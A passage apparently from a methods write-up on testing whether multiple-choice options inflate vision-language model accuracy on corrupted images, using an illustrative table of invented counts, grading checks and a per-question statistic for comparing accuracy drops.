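4. Grade the open answers without telling the grader which image the model saw, and have people check a sample from both image conditions.
5. Repeat both formats without the image to measure their blind floors.

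Every question then falls into one of four groups for each image condition. The counts below are invented for 1,000 questions and match the example in which a model can still rule out some options from a damaged image.

| Open-ended answer | Multiple-choice answer | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 580 | 180 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 320 |
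| Wrong | Wrong | 280 | 480 |

Open-ended accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, and multiple-choice accuracy from 70% to 50%. The third row explains the difference. On corrupted images, the model answers 800 questions wrong in the open-ended format. Random guessing among the options would get about 200 of these right, but the model gets 320, so the options add about 120 correct answers beyond guessing. On clean images, guessing would get 100 right and the model gets 120.

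Some answers may fall in the third row because a strict grader rejected a correct open answer. In the second row, the model answers correctly without options but chooses wrongly with them, which can result from selection bias, failed answer extraction or a grader that is too generous. If more answers fall in this row when the images are corrupted, the tester should read those replies before drawing conclusions about the model's vision.

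A third score would help separate the effect of the grading from the effect of showing the options. The tester can collect the model's open answer without showing it the options, then have another program match that answer to the nearest option. If "a long vehicle with many windows" is wrong under open grading but matches "bus", the difference comes from the scoring. If the open answer matches no option but the model chooses "bus" when it sees the list, then seeing the list helped.

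To test whether the two drops differ, the tester can calculate one number for each question:

$$D_i = (M_{i,\text{clean}} - M_{i,\text{corrupted}}) - (O_{i,\text{clean}} - O_{i,\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $M$ is the multiple-choice score and $O$ is the open-ended score, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of $D_i$ is the difference between the drops, and its spread across questions gives the margin of error. If $D_i$ is 1 or −1 for about 40% of the questions and 0 for the rest, the tester would need roughly 1,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If the tester uses several corruptions, they have to group all results for one question when calculating the margin of error, because those results aren't independent.

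With four options and a perfect grader, guessing alone should make the multiple-choice drop a quarter smaller than the open-ended drop. Equal drops would therefore need another explanation, and would not show that the options had no effect. The tester should compare the multiple-choice drop with both the full open-ended drop and three quarters of it.

Testing one corruption at one severity would take 7,200 replies per model, with 1,200 questions asked in two formats and with clean, corrupted and missing images. That is less than 4% of the replies in VLM-RobustBench's full sweep, and only half of the 7,200 would need a free-text grader.
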